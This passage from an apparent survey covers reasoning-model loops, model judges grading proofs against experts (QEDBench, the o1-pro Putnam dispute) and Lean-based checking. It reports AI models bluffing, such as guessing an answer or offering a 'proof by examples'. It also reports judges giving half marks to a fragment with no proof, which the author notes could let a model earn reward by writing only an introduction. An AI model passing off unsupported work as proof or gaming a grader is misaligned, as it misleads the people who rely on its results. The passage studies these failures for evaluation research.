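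Their evidence on distillation doesn't conflict directly either. Duan and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a distilled model that looped in only 15% of runs, about half the rate of Qwen3-8B. This shows that distilled models can be fairly stable, but Pipis and colleagues compared students with their own teachers. However, both OpenThinker3 students are much smaller than their teacher, QwQ-32B, so size alone could account for the gap between them. On the AIME problems, a distilled Qwen model of the same size as QwQ-32B looped in 37% of responses, against QwQ's 4%. This suggests that training matters as well as size, but the distilled model had a teacher other than QwQ-32B.

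*When Does In-Context Search Help?* also finds fewer semantic loops in larger models. Overall, the evidence suggests that model size affects looping in text, and that long calculations are a separate problem.

### Loops and length limits

When a trace reaches the length limit, the model may have been looping or making slow progress. A higher limit could let it finish if it was making progress, but would probably produce only more repetition if it was looping. The grader gets no written solution in either case, so telling them apart requires access to the trace.

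Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, distinguished traces that repeat from other traces that reach the token limit. They gave programming tasks to seven open models from 2025, using greedy decoding and a limit of about 32,000 tokens. On several combinations of model and test, more than half the traces reached the limit before the model had begun its answer. They then used a program to check whether the end of each trace repeated itself at least three times over a stretch of 2,000 characters or more.

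Of the traces that reached the limit, 94% contained a loop. In six of the seven models the share was between 85% and 100%, but in OLMo3-7B it was only 62%. The remaining 38% of that model's traces could be reasoning that was still making progress and needed more space, or they could repeat the same ideas in different words, which the program couldn't detect. The overall figure probably depends on greedy decoding, which makes loops more likely, and it may not hold for proofs.

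*When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) counts a trace as persistent looping only if it reaches the limit and its wording keeps recurring. It has a separate category for models that keep reconsidering without repeating themselves. Pipis and colleagues, however, count a trace as looping even if the model eventually stops looping and answers. Loop rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

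### Evidence from models of 2026

Newer models still get stuck in loops. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, studied Google's Gemma 4 models, which often loop when asked for a long list of facts. When asked to name the 88 constellations, the smallest model got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" for each of the remaining 41. With the settings that produced the most loops, seven of eight responses looped.

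Reasoning didn't reliably prevent looping. When the 31-billion-parameter model had to list the episodes of the television series *The Wire*, five of eight responses looped with reasoning on and none with it off. Lazaridis and colleagues also saw what they call doom looping, in which the larger models spent thousands of tokens repeatedly correcting a fact they apparently couldn't recall. A model that only partly recalls a theorem could get stuck in the same way, though these tests involved no proofs.

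*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two NVIDIA models, describes a similar failure in a banking task for AI agents (systems that use tools over many steps). A model investigated thoroughly, concluded that something was not the case, and then repeatedly reopened the question. Before a late stage of training, this happened in 153 of 776 runs.

The evidence for the strongest closed models of 2026 is indirect. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a safeguard that stops a run when a model keeps submitting equivalent answers, which suggests the safeguard's designers expected such repetition. The paper applied it to tests including FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but gives no loop rate. None of these studies reports how often current models loop when they write proofs.

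### Remedies that change how the program picks words

Developers of open reasoning models commonly recommend a temperature well above zero because it can reduce looping. In the LoopBench table, statement loops in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 61% to 4% as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 1.0. Numerical loops were more persistent, and in Phi-4-reasoning they nearly doubled. A higher temperature also makes every other choice more random, which can lead the model to replace a correct algebraic step with a wrong one. Raising the temperature works best when the model's errors are small, as in the second route experiment, where the routes at temperature 1 were about as short as those of a perfect learner.

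A repetition penalty acts more directly by lowering the probability of tokens that have already appeared. This is risky in mathematics, where a proof has to repeat the same symbols and phrases many times. Lazaridis and colleagues found a similar problem in code. Under a strong penalty, one Gemma 4 model invented commands because the correct one had already occurred, and 22 of 30 programs ran to the length limit. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* reports that DRY, a penalty on repeated sequences, lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks by up to 14.2 percentage points.

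### Stopping a loop early

Another approach is to watch for signs of a loop and interrupt the model. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to score each sentence by how closely the model's internal activity resembled that of a loop. Single scores are noisy, so they added them up in a running total:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here xᵢ is the score of sentence i, and r is the average score in normal traces. If r is 1, the scores 0, 3, 0, 0 give totals of 0, 2, 1, 0, so a single spike soon fades. Scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 give totals of 1, 2, 3, 4. The alarm goes off only when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row.

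Across eight models, the method predicted 64% to 76% of statement loops, on average about 37 to 51 sentences before the text began to repeat. But it also falsely flagged 24% to 34% of normal traces. At least a third of the traces in the test looped, but loops are much rarer in ordinary use. For Qwen3-8B, the detection rate was 64% and the false-alarm rate was 30%. If 10 in 100 of its runs looped, the method would catch about 6 of them and interrupt 27 sound ones.

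Duan and colleagues inserted an instruction to conclude and give the answer. When an early warning triggered the instruction, between 66% and 88% of the models' statement loops ended within about 4,000 tokens, compared with 58% to 82% when it came after the text had begun to repeat. They measured whether the model finished its trace, not whether its answer was right. A model that has no proof may well bluff when told to conclude, so this remedy could replace a missing solution with a false one.

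Twist and colleagues tested a simpler rule that ends the trace after a fixed number of tokens, leaving room for an answer. Models that had often run out of tokens did better under this rule. Even turning reasoning off could be competitive for these models, simply because they then produced an answer. Larger models still benefited from reasoning on harder tasks, so a limit that suits a small model may cut off a larger one that is making progress.

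### Changing the model itself

Training can address the errors that make loops likely. In the second route experiment, Pipis and colleagues changed the training examples so that they slightly favoured paths not yet tried. Greedy decoding then reached the goal every time and never took the same path twice. For real models, they suggest finding the steps in a teacher's trace that the student struggles to learn and adding short hints there. They haven't tested this.

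The Nemotron report has the most striking result outside a toy problem. After a late training stage called MOPD, only one loop remained on the banking task. The share of runs cut off by the length limit fell from 20.9% to 0.3%, and the average output shrank from about 35,000 tokens to 14,000. The comparison covers one task, and the researchers identified the loops by reading the traces, but a drop this large is unlikely to be chance. In a related approach, *Know When to Stop* (2026) uses repetition as one signal for choosing which segments of a trace to discourage during training.

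Lazaridis and colleagues edited parts of the Gemma 4 models without retraining them. In the smallest model, reversing the effect of a single neuron (one of the model's many small computing units) removed the loops on the prompts they had used to choose that neuron. On new prompts and repeats across all four models, loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 responses, with no detectable loss on general tests. The edits could stop a model from repeating a name but couldn't supply a fact it lacked, and when the researchers allowed longer responses, the remaining failures in the two larger models shifted towards doom looping.

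## How human graders and model judges find these errors

When a model loops until it reaches its length limit, the grader has no solution to mark. The other failures produce a solution, usually in confident, well-organised prose. Experts look first for the crux, the step where the difficulty lies, because errors elsewhere are often easy to repair. They also check the hypotheses of each cited result, trace what each step depends on, and decide whether any gap is routine.

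### How an expert grades a proof

One problem in *QEDBench* illustrates most of this. In a version with round numbers, a graph has 100 vertices, and every set of exactly 50 vertices has at least 60 neighbours in total. Each of the sets W₁, W₂, …, Wₖ contains at least 90 of the vertices. The task is to prove that one can walk along the edges from a vertex in W₁ to one in W₂, then to one in W₃, and so on. The proof works by tracking every vertex that such a walk could have reached.

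1. The walk can start anywhere in W₁, so it has at least 90 possible starting points, which is more than 50.
2. Suppose that after some number of steps the walk could be at any of at least 50 vertices. Any 50 of these have at least 60 neighbours.
3. At most 10 vertices lie outside the next set, so at least 50 of those neighbours lie inside it. The walk can continue to any of them, and the argument repeats.
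4. At the end, pick any vertex the walk could have reached and work backwards to find the route.

The key part is the count in Step 3, which shows that at least 50 vertices remain reachable. A solution that picks one vertex at a time can get stuck, because all the neighbours of the chosen vertex may be among the 10 outside the next set.

Step 2 depends on a hypothesis about sets of exactly 50 vertices. A solution that applies this hypothesis directly to 70 reachable vertices omits a line of the proof. The gap is routine to fill, since the hypothesis applies to any 50 of the 70, and the full 70 have at least as many neighbours as those 50.

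The experts in *QEDBench* scored solutions on a scale with six steps. The right-hand column applies it to this problem.

| Score | General meaning | In the walk problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete and rigorous | The counting argument, with each step justified |
| 0.9 | Correct apart from an oversight | Omits how to work backwards to the route |
| 0.75 | One small error that does not spread | Applies the hypothesis to more than 50 vertices, with no sign of knowing why this works |
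| 0.5 | Several small errors, or a medium one that affects later steps | Picks one vertex at a time without showing that the walk can continue |
| 0.25 | A large early error, or little understanding | Claims that having many neighbours guarantees a walk, without an argument |
| 0 | Wrong, missing or resting on made-up facts | Relies on a theorem that does not exist |

A score of 0.9 or more counts as a pass. In this problem, a solution that skips the choice of 50 vertices passes if it shows elsewhere that the solver understands that step, and fails otherwise. Two careful graders could easily disagree about whether a solution shows this understanding.

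Tracing what a proof depends on takes more knowledge of the subject. Another *QEDBench* problem concerned the distribution of prime numbers, and the expert thought its wording strongly suggested that solvers shouldn't assume the prime number theorem. That theorem states that the number of primes up to x is roughly x/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. GPT-5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 assumed it anyway, which the expert said made the question pointless. OpenAI's o3-deep-research tried to avoid the theorem but used an equivalent fact, that the nth prime is roughly n ln n. A grader searching for the theorem's name would have missed this.

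Expert grading is also inexact. In this case, GPT-5 Pro received 0.25 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 received 0.5, although both received the same comment.

The referees of First Proof's research problems used a scale closer to that of an academic journal. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, they graded each solution as flawless, publishable with minor revisions, publishable with major revisions, or rejected. A solution with sound mathematics could still need minor revisions if its citations were inadequate.

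### The dispute over o1-pro's Putnam score

A grader who reads less closely can reach a very different score. The Putnam is a mathematics competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, and its graders mark written proofs out of 10. In December 2024, a post on social media claimed that OpenAI's o1 had done very well on that year's exam. Rute, Renshaw and Myers (2024) looked into the claim in *Putnam 2024*, an online discussion among Lean users. The poster had not published the model's answers, so the participants read o1-pro solutions that the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks had posted.

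Renshaw doubted one step in the first solution and then decided it was correct. Myers found a gap further on, in an argument by descent. Such an argument proves that an equation has no solution in positive whole numbers by showing that any solution would lead to a smaller one, which can't continue forever because positive whole numbers can't keep shrinking.

The model had shown that in 2a² + 3b² = 4c² both a and b must be even. Writing a = 2a₁ and b = 2b₁ then gives 2a₁² + 3b₁² = c². The coefficient 4 is gone, so this is a different equation and the descent has not yet begun. Remainders after division by 4 don't force the numbers in the new equation to be even. For example, if a₁ = b₁ = c = 1, the two sides are 5 and 1, which both leave a remainder of 1. Remainders after division by 8 do force all three numbers to be even, which makes a real descent possible. The proof was therefore repairable,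 but only by someone who noticed that the equation had changed.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, read two of the other answers. One question asked for all primes with a certain property. The model found that 7 worked, argued that larger primes seemed unlikely to work because the property was so unusual, and gave 7 as the only answer. Buzzard thought this was worth 1 point out of 10 at most. In the other answer, the model guessed a rule for a sequence from the form of a related formula. By Buzzard's calculation, the rule gave only the first two terms correctly.

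Hendrycks tried again with a prompt that stressed rigour. Rute linked to a social media user's scores for both sets of answers, and thought the new prompt had helped only a little. Nobody graded the answers officially, so o1-pro has no agreed score. Buzzard (2025) later described the Putnam answers he had seen as "abysmal".

The answer "7" shows why the estimates could differ so much. If 7 is the only such prime, a grader who checks only final answers will give full marks for a guess. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) reports a more systematic test, in which experts graded full solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad within hours of their release. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 25%, and every other model tested scored below 5%.

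### Seven model judges compared with experts

For *QEDBench*, 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours in total grading the solutions that five models wrote to its 272 problems. A model judge whose grades matched theirs would save much of that time, so *QEDBench* also had seven models grade the same solutions.

The experts passed 67.7% of the solutions, compared with 72.2% for DeepSeek-V3, 74.1% for GPT-5.2 Pro and 90.2% for Llama 4 Maverick. A judge can have a pass rate close to the experts' and still disagree with them about which proofs pass. Of every 1,000 solutions, DeepSeek-V3 passed about 128 of the 323 that the experts failed, and failed about 83 of the 677 that they passed. The two kinds of mistake partly cancel out, so DeepSeek-V3 passed 722 in total.

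*QEDBench* therefore reports two error rates. The leniency rate is the share of expert-failed solutions that the judge passes, and the harshness rate is the share of expert-passed solutions that the judge fails. The table gives both rates under the expert rubric, which the human graders used, and under the stricter course rubric. The figures marked "about" are derived from the pass and leniency rates.

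| Judge | Leniency, expert rubric | Leniency, course rubric | Harshness, expert rubric | Harshness, course rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.0% | 34.4% | about 9% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6% | 35.1% | 12.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.8% | 72.1% | about 2% | 3.4% |

Under the course rubric, the leniency rates of the other four judges ranged from 39.4% for Grok 4 to 59.5% for Qwen 2.5 Max.

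The share of passed proofs that are flawed is a more useful number for someone who relies on a judge. By the experts' standard, about one in six of the proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro passes are flawed, and more than one in four of those that Llama 4 Maverick passes. The experts failed about one in three solutions overall, so a pass from Llama 4 Maverick provides very little information.

The judges missed some serious errors. All seven overlooked a circular step in the proof that automorphisms of Q(√5) fix the rational numbers, and *QEDBench* names Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 among those that gave the proof full marks. The expert found the circular step by writing out the missing algebra. The solution relied on φ(q) = qφ(1), but the rule for products gives only φ(q) = φ(q)φ(1). Replacing φ(q) with q on the right-hand side assumes the claim being proved.

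The model judges also missed the false bound on the number of connected sets. The expert gave that solution 0.25, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro gave it 0.75 and GPT-5.2 Pro gave it 0.5. The only fault the models listed in their explanations was that the solution was unfinished.

The leniency rates also include much smaller disagreements, because a score of 0.75 counts as a failure. One problem was to show that polynomials with whole-number coefficients and polynomials with real coefficients form different algebraic structures. All five solutions received 0.75. The expert called one "basically correct" and noted that the proof did not rely on its one incorrect sentence. A judge that passed this solution would count as lenient, just like a judge that passed a circular proof.

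Some of the problems were faulty too. On one of them, GPT-5 Pro received 0 for concluding that the claim was false. Three other solutions also received 0, and the expert commented on them that something was wrong with the problem statement. If the claim was false, GPT-5 Pro deserved credit. *QEDBench* doesn't separate such cases from serious errors, so the leniency rates probably overstate how often the judges missed a broken argument.

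There may also be a bias in favour of GPT-5.2 Pro, which drafted the rubrics before the experts revised them. *QEDBench* acknowledges this.

### A proof that stops after one line

Judges can give credit to a solution that ends before the proof begins, even though this should be the easiest failure to catch. *QEDBench* describes a solution by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that restated a theorem about minimum spanning trees (sets of edges that connect a whole network with the lowest total weight) and then broke off at "We prove both directions separatel". Five judges gave it scores between 0.5 and 0.75.

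The model judges' explanations identified the problem. Grok 4 described a "total lack of proof content" but still awarded half marks for restating the theorem. Gemini 3.0 Pro described the text as a fragment and awarded 0.75. On the experts' scale, a missing proof scores 0. Even the restatement did not deserve credit, because one direction of the theorem was false.

The judges had to return a score without any other text and were asked to explain it only afterwards. The explanations may therefore be justifications of a score already chosen, which would help explain why they fit the scores so badly.

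But the human graders may have seen a longer text. In a published comment on this solution, the expert objects to its attempt to prove the false direction and to its incomplete list of cases, neither of which appears in a single unfinished sentence. The judges also said the solution with the false bound breaks off, which the expert doesn't mention when commenting on it. If the judges received shortened versions, some of the errors they missed may have been in the text that was cut.

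This would weaken some of the comparisons with the experts, but it wouldn't justify the marks for the fragment, because the judges gave half marks or more to a text they described as having no proof. These scores don't affect the leniency rates, which count only scores of 0.9 and above. They matter more when developers use a judge's scores as training rewards, because a model could then earn half the available reward by writing only an introduction.

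### Whether a stricter rubric changes the scores

*QEDBench* tested whether telling judges about a course's rules helps them notice theorems that the course forbids. Under the expert rubric, the prompt allowed standard graduate-level theorems. Under the course rubric, it told judges to penalise advanced results used without derivation, and the rubrics also listed what the course permitted.

GPT-5.2 Pro's scores had a correlation with the human scores of 0.69 under the expert rubric and 0.67 under the course rubric, and the average difference from the human score rose from 0.13 to 0.14. *QEDBench* concludes that the judge's own standard for a good proof largely overrides its instructions, and calls this "rubric insensitivity".

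The comparison can't establish that, because the human scores followed the expert rubric both times. Suppose a solution correctly uses a theorem that the course forbids, and the expert gives it 1. A judge that ignores the ban also gives it 1 and agrees with the expert. If the judge obeys the ban, it might give the solution 0.25, which would look like a mistake and lower its correlation with the expert scores.

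How far the correlation would fall depends on how many solutions used a forbidden theorem, which *QEDBench* doesn't report. If few did, the correlation would hardly change whether or not the judge followed its instructions. The two rubrics also overlap heavily. In the walk problem, both give 0.75 for applying the hypothesis to too large a set without justification, and both penalise using an advanced result without checking that it applies.

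The leniency and harshness rates show that the instruction had some effect. All three judges in the table failed more solutions under the course rubric, including some that the experts had passed. An appendix to *QEDBench* treats DeepSeek-V3's higher harshness rate as a sign that the model followed the instruction, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's main conclusion. Some of the extra failing grades may have been correct under the course's rules.

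*QEDBench* also argues that the experts often enforced course-like rules without being told to. The problem about primes supports this, although the restriction there came from the question's wording. If the experts did this often, their scores mix the two rubrics and are an unclear standard for either. A better test would have experts grade the same solutions under each rubric, and would compare the judge's scores with theirs only on solutions that use a forbidden theorem.

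### Too lax and too strict about the same thing

Guo and colleagues found the opposite problem in their judge, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes marked correct proofs as incomplete for using an unfamiliar theorem. In one example they print, the judge required the proof to start from the conditions given in the problem. The problem had no such requirement, so they counted this as the judge's mistake.

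Their prompt required the judge to check each proof against a list of error types and to fail the whole proof for a single error of any type. One unnecessary objection to a citation was therefore enough to reject a sound argument.

Two other judges passed a larger share of the same proofs. Averaged over the ten original models, the pass rate was 29% with Gemini, 42% with the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 and 51% with ByteDance's Doubao-1.6-thinking-pro. OpenAI's o3 scored 32.5%, 46.5% or 63.5% depending on the judge. The ranking of the models stayed much the same, so such scores are better for comparing models than for estimating how many of their proofs are correct.

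The findings about lax and strict judges are compatible. Both errors could come from judging a theorem by how well known it is instead of by whether the solver may use it. Such a judge will accept the dominated convergence theorem even in a course that hasn't reached it, but may object to an obscure lemma that the course proved the week before. Neither *QEDBench* nor Guo and colleagues tested this explanation directly, but it fits both sets of results.

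Judges also differ from experts about how much detail a proof needs. In complex analysis, Grok 4's scores in *QEDBench* were on average 0.15 below the experts', and DeepSeek-V3's were 0.14 below. *QEDBench* attributes this to standard steps that specialists accept without comment. In combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct something new, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 0.36 above the experts', and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 above. Telling every judge to be stricter would bring the combinatorics scores closer to the experts' but push the complex analysis scores further below them.

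### Unwritten conventions in a proof course

Even a detailed rubric may leave out what a course's graders take for granted. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, studied this in an undergraduate course on economics and computing. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and a model-based grader each marked 30 students' answers to the hardest proof question on an assignment, which had five linked parts.

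The model was o3-mini, which OpenAI released in early 2025. It received the problem, the rubric and the instructor's solution. Two copies graded each part independently, and a third chose the better result.

The two human graders chose the same rubric category for solution quality 87% of the time. The model agreed with the graduate assistant 67% of the time and with the undergraduate 63% of the time. The gap was widest on the last part, where the human graders agreed on 28 of the 30 answers and the model agreed with each of them on only 10. A grader of later parts has to decide how far to forgive an error carried over from an earlier part, and the human graders apparently decided this similarly.

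When the assistants disagreed with each other, one of them had often overlooked an error. In its disagreements with the assistants, the model often found a real mistake but put the answer in a lower category than they did. It also marked answers down for skipping steps that the course's conventions allowed them to skip, and sometimes for taking a different approach from the instructor's.

The model's comments were more useful than its marks. Thirteen other teaching assistants ranked anonymous feedback on the same answers. When the options were the model's feedback, either assistant's feedback, or feedback written from scratch, they ranked the model's first in 28 of 81 cases, more than any other option, but last in 23. They liked its detail when an answer had major errors but found it too long when the answer was mostly right.

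This was one question in one course, with a fairly old model, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. The grading was strict here but lenient in *QEDBench*, possibly because judges favor solutions that look complete. Students tend to leave out routine steps, so such a judge would grade them too harshly, and it would be too lenient with models, which tend to write polished, complete-looking solutions. But the two studies also used different judges, prompts and rubrics, any of which could explain the difference.

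### Why a judge can grade a whole exam well

Model judges seem to do much better in the Karlsruhe exam study. Dinh and colleagues also used models to grade the answers, and the scores from the best judge, GPT-4V, correlated at 0.948 with the lecturers'. GPT-5.2 Pro, a much newer model, reached only 0.69 in *QEDBench*.

The 0.948 compares total scores for whole exams, whereas the 0.69 compares scores for single solutions. On single questions, Dinh and colleagues' judges reached correlations of about 0.7 at best, almost the same as in *QEDBench*.

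Totals are easier to match because random errors partly cancel. Suppose an exam has 15 questions worth 10 points each, and the judge is typically off by 2 points (20%) on each, as often too high as too low. The typical error over the whole exam is then 2 × √15, or about 8 points out of 150, which is about 5%. The best and worst models' averages were about 38 percentage points apart, so errors of this size would rarely hide the difference between a strong and a weak model.

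A judge can also be consistently lenient and still correlate highly with human graders. If it added 10 points to the human grade on every exam, the correlation would be perfect. Correlation shows whether a judge puts solutions in the right order, but someone deciding whether to trust a particular proof needs the leniency rate.

GPT-4V's grades also agreed least with the lecturers' grades on answers by the strongest model, Claude 3 Opus. The correlation there was 0.48, compared with 0.81 on answers by Llava, the weakest model. Plainly wrong answers are easy to grade, so a judge tested mainly on weak solutions may look more reliable than it would on strong ones.

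### Ways to improve a model judge

Giving the judge a reference solution usually helps. Dinh and colleagues tested this on text-only questions, with no graded examples in the prompt. The reference solution raised the correlation with lecturers' grades from 0.61 to 0.70 for GPT-4V and from 0.45 to 0.60 for Llama 3. Without one, GPT-4V always ranked itself above Claude, while the lecturers ranked Claude slightly higher.

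Mixtral, the weakest of the three judges, gave full marks to 67.6% of answers when it had neither references nor examples, and only 18% of those answers deserved full marks. References and examples both reduced this tendency, but examples could also mislead. When given one graded answer to the same question and no reference, Mixtral and GPT-4V copied that answer's grade 25% of the time.

A judge given a reference solution may penalise a valid proof that takes another route, as the teaching-assistant study shows. A rubric can reduce this risk by describing several acceptable approaches. One *QEDBench* rubric for a combinatorics problem describes two, pairing off terms so that they cancel and using generating functions. The grader must also check whether the solution treats even and odd numbers separately, because that is where mistakes are most likely.

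Some rubrics assign points to individual steps. *Putnam-like dataset summary* (2025) describes a set of competition problems whose reference solutions are divided into steps worth 10 points in total. Human experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro both graded six models' answers, and the dataset includes all the grades and comments, so readers can see where the graders disagree. Step-by-step marking would give little or no credit to a solution that only restates the problem. It works less well for circular proofs, which may contain every expected step but justify them with the wrong reasons.

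Another option is to grade each proof several times. Suppose that a judge has the same error rates as GPT-5.2 Pro, passing 38% of flawed proofs and failing 9% of sound ones, and that its errors on separate runs are independent.

| Rule | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 38% | 9% |
| Majority of three runs | 32% | 2% |
| All three runs must pass | 5% | 25% |

A majority vote mainly keeps sound proofs from being rejected. Requiring three passes catches far more errors but rejects a quarter of the correct work. In practice the gains would be smaller, because repeated runs of one model are likely to miss the same errors. The majority vote that Petrov and colleagues used agreed well with human labels, but their judge had the easier task of deciding whether a response had accepted a false statement.

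*QEDBench* recommends combining different models instead, although it doesn't measure how well this works. If all seven judges scored the circular proof about Q(√5) as highly as the three that *QEDBench* names, it would have passed a panel of all seven under any voting rule. One such case doesn't show that the judges tend to make the same mistakes, because even if their mistakes were independent, all seven would probably pass one or two of the roughly 440 solutions that the experts failed.

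Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using models to point out possible errors and having a person assign the mark. This uses the model's ability to find mistakes without relying on it to judge how serious they are. A teaching assistant can dismiss an objection to a missing step if the course allows students to skip it. But the assistant still has to read the whole proof to catch errors the model doesn't flag.

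## What a proof assistant can and cannot check

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof, but someone must first write the proof in the program's formal language. Lean is a widely used example. Its main library, Mathlib, is a large collection of definitions, and of theorems whose proofs Lean has checked. Lean checks the whole argument, whereas the program that marked the SATQuest puzzles only had to test a final answer.

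### How Lean checks a short proof

OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* describes an early model that wrote Lean proofs. One of its examples depends on removing the absolute value from |x − 2| when x is less than 2. In the current version of Lean, a proof of that step can look like this:

```
theorem distance (x : ℝ) (h : x < 2) : |x - 2| = 2 - x := by
  have h₂ : x - 2 < 0 := by linarith
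  rw [abs_of_neg h₂]
  ring
```

The first line states the claim and names the hypothesis x < 2 h. The second line proves that x − 2 is negative and names this fact h₂. The third line cites abs_of_neg, a library theorem that |a| = −a whenever a < 0. Writing h₂ after the theorem's name gives Lean the proof that x − 2 < 0, so Lean can replace |x − 2| with −(x − 2). The last line does the remaining algebra.

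The commands "linarith" and "ring" are tactics, short programs that search for part of a proof. Users don't have to trust them, because a tactic must produce a fully detailed argument that a small core program, the kernel, then checks. If a solver deletes the hypothesis x < 2, the second line fails. The claim is then false, since x = 5 gives |x − 2| = 3 but 2 − x = −3.

The same check catches the bad citations in the calculus example. Lean rejects the invented "bounded area theorem" because Mathlib, its library, has no theorem of that name, and a solver who stated it as a new lemma would have to prove it, which is impossible. Mathlib contains the dominated convergence theorem, but a solver who cites it must supply the function g and prove that it meets the theorem's conditions. That can't be done for fₙ. For xⁿ, g = 1 works, but the solver has to write out the proof.

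Lean also processes a file in order, so a proof can cite only results that come before it. The main exception is induction, where a proof may use the claim for smaller cases if Lean can confirm that the cases keep shrinking. The circular proof about Q(√5) uses φ(1/n) = 1/n before proving it, so Lean would report an error at that line.

Lean can report an error even when the mathematics is correct. It gives the same message for an invented theorem as for a genuine one that nobody has added to the library. It also rejects proofs with gaps that most graders would accept as routine.

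### Limiting the library to what a course allows

Mathlib contains far more than any one course covers, so a proof that passes Lean's check may still use a theorem from outside the course. For example, Mathlib includes the fact that automorphisms fix the rational numbers, and a solver could cite that fact instead of giving the four-step argument about Q(√5).

A full library also weakens the protection against circular proofs. Lean accepts the one-line proof of Rolle's theorem from the mean value theorem, because Mathlib has already proved the mean value theorem from its own version of Rolle's. The logic is sound, but a lecturer would still call the answer circular, because the solver has only derived a second copy of Rolle's theorem from the first.

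A course could prevent this by providing a smaller library that stops just before the theorem in question. *LeanTutor* (Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutoring system for proofs that uses a similar rule. Its exercises come from the Natural Number Game, an online introduction to Lean that builds up arithmetic from a few basic rules. When choosing a next step to suggest, the system rejects any that uses the theorem being proved or one that the game introduces later. The paper describes this filter only for the system's suggestions, not for the steps that students write.

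Tactics make such limits harder to enforce. The tactic simp simplifies expressions using a large set of library theorems that the solver doesn't have to name. Patel and colleagues left out the game's proofs that use simp because it can sometimes finish a complex proof easily. Even linarith would be too strong for an exercise that asks students to derive x − 2 < 0 from the basic rules for inequalities. A course could ban particular tactics, or use a program to compare the theorems in a finished proof with the course's list of available results. The second method would also find many minor lemmas that mathematicians wouldn't bother to cite.

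### Language models in a course taught with a theorem prover

Some courses already require formal proofs. *LLMs Take Logic & Computation*, a set of slides from May 2025, describes a test of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT on a first-year university course taught with the theorem prover ACL2s. The models had the course textbook in their prompts. On one exam, Gemini scored 67.5 out of 80, Claude 65.5 and ChatGPT 51, while the students averaged 70.5. The slides don't give the model versions. A three-point gap on one exam is weak evidence that the average student was better than Gemini.

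The homework was about showing that functions always stop. ACL2s requires this before it accepts a function, because otherwise someone could define f(x) = f(x) + 1, subtract f(x) from both sides and conclude that 0 = 1. The usual method is to find a measure, a whole number that can't be negative and gets smaller at every step.

One measure in the slides counts the steps that remain when a function is run on a pair of numbers a and b. If b is less than a, the function adds 2 to b. If b is greater than a, it replaces a with b + 1 and b with the old a. It stops when they are equal. Starting from (5, 2), this gives (5, 4), (5, 6), (7, 5) and (7, 7). A measure has to shrink at every step, and the difference between the numbers doesn't, since it goes 3, 1, 1, 2, 0. The number of remaining steps does shrink each time, going 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, but its formula needs separate cases.

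The models could revise their homework after seeing the errors the prover reported. In one case, a model kept proposing new measures after being told that the previous ones had failed. At one point it offered a "proof by examples". When the user objected, it politely agreed and went back to proposing measures that failed. The prover kept a false proof from passing, but it couldn't supply the missing idea. This resembles a loop in a reasoning trace, except that the user could see each failure.

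Error messages were more useful on another function. ACL2s produced a counterexample showing that ChatGPT's measure wasn't always a whole number of the required kind, and ChatGPT used this and the textbook to find a solution. It didn't find one when the user left out the contents of the error messages. Gemini and Claude reported that they couldn't solve the same problem.

The slides also describe a function that Claude couldn't handle three weeks before the talk. Two weeks later it succeeded using error messages, and by the time of the talk it succeeded on the first attempt. The slides say Claude may have used earlier conversations, so the change may not show that the model had improved.

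### LeanTutor and the problem of translation

Most students write proofs in ordinary language, so a tutor based on Lean has to translate them. LeanTutor works in three stages. In the first, a language model translates the student's proof into Lean one step at a time, and Lean checks each step as it arrives. If the proof contains an error or stops early, a second stage searches for a next step that could lead to a complete proof. The third stage turns the results into feedback that describes the error, offers a hint and gives an explicit next step.

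Patel and colleagues tested the system on proofs they wrote themselves, half in a style that relies on equations and half in one that names the theorems used. They made incorrect versions by deleting one step near the end. For example, one proof that a + b = b + a requires showing that a + d + 1 = d + a + 1. The incorrect version goes straight to this equation without using the induction hypothesis that a + d = d + a. The equation is true, so a quick reader might miss the gap, but Lean rejects the step.

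The translator was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. It received a list of the available theorems and, in some tests, a reference solution in both English and Lean. The translation of an incorrect proof counted as a success only if the model translated the sound steps faithfully and Lean then reported an error at the faulty one.

| Method | Single steps translated | Correct proofs translated | Incorrect proofs handled |
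|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, no reference solution | 32.9% | 6.7% | 14.4% |
| Step by step, with reference solution | 56.8% | 18.0% | 30.1% |
| Whole proof at once, with reference solution | 51.8% | 26.7% | 21.9% |

The reference solution helped, but in about half of the mistranslated steps, the model had copied a step from the reference instead of translating what the student had written. When it translated whole proofs at once with a reference, 50 of the 150 correct proofs passed Lean's check, but only 40 translations counted as faithful. At least ten therefore passed without being judged faithful to the student's argument, although the test was strict and may have rejected some translations over harmless differences.

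Two computer science graduate students rated feedback on 21 incorrect proofs from 1 to 5, without knowing whether it came from LeanTutor or from the language model alone. LeanTutor's hints averaged 3.7 for accuracy and the model's averaged 3.1. For the suggested next step, the scores were 3.7 and 2.8. Both scored 3.4 for identifying the error, which is surprising because Lean's check should help most there. The 21 proofs were drawn from those the system had translated successfully, so the scores reflect its best case.

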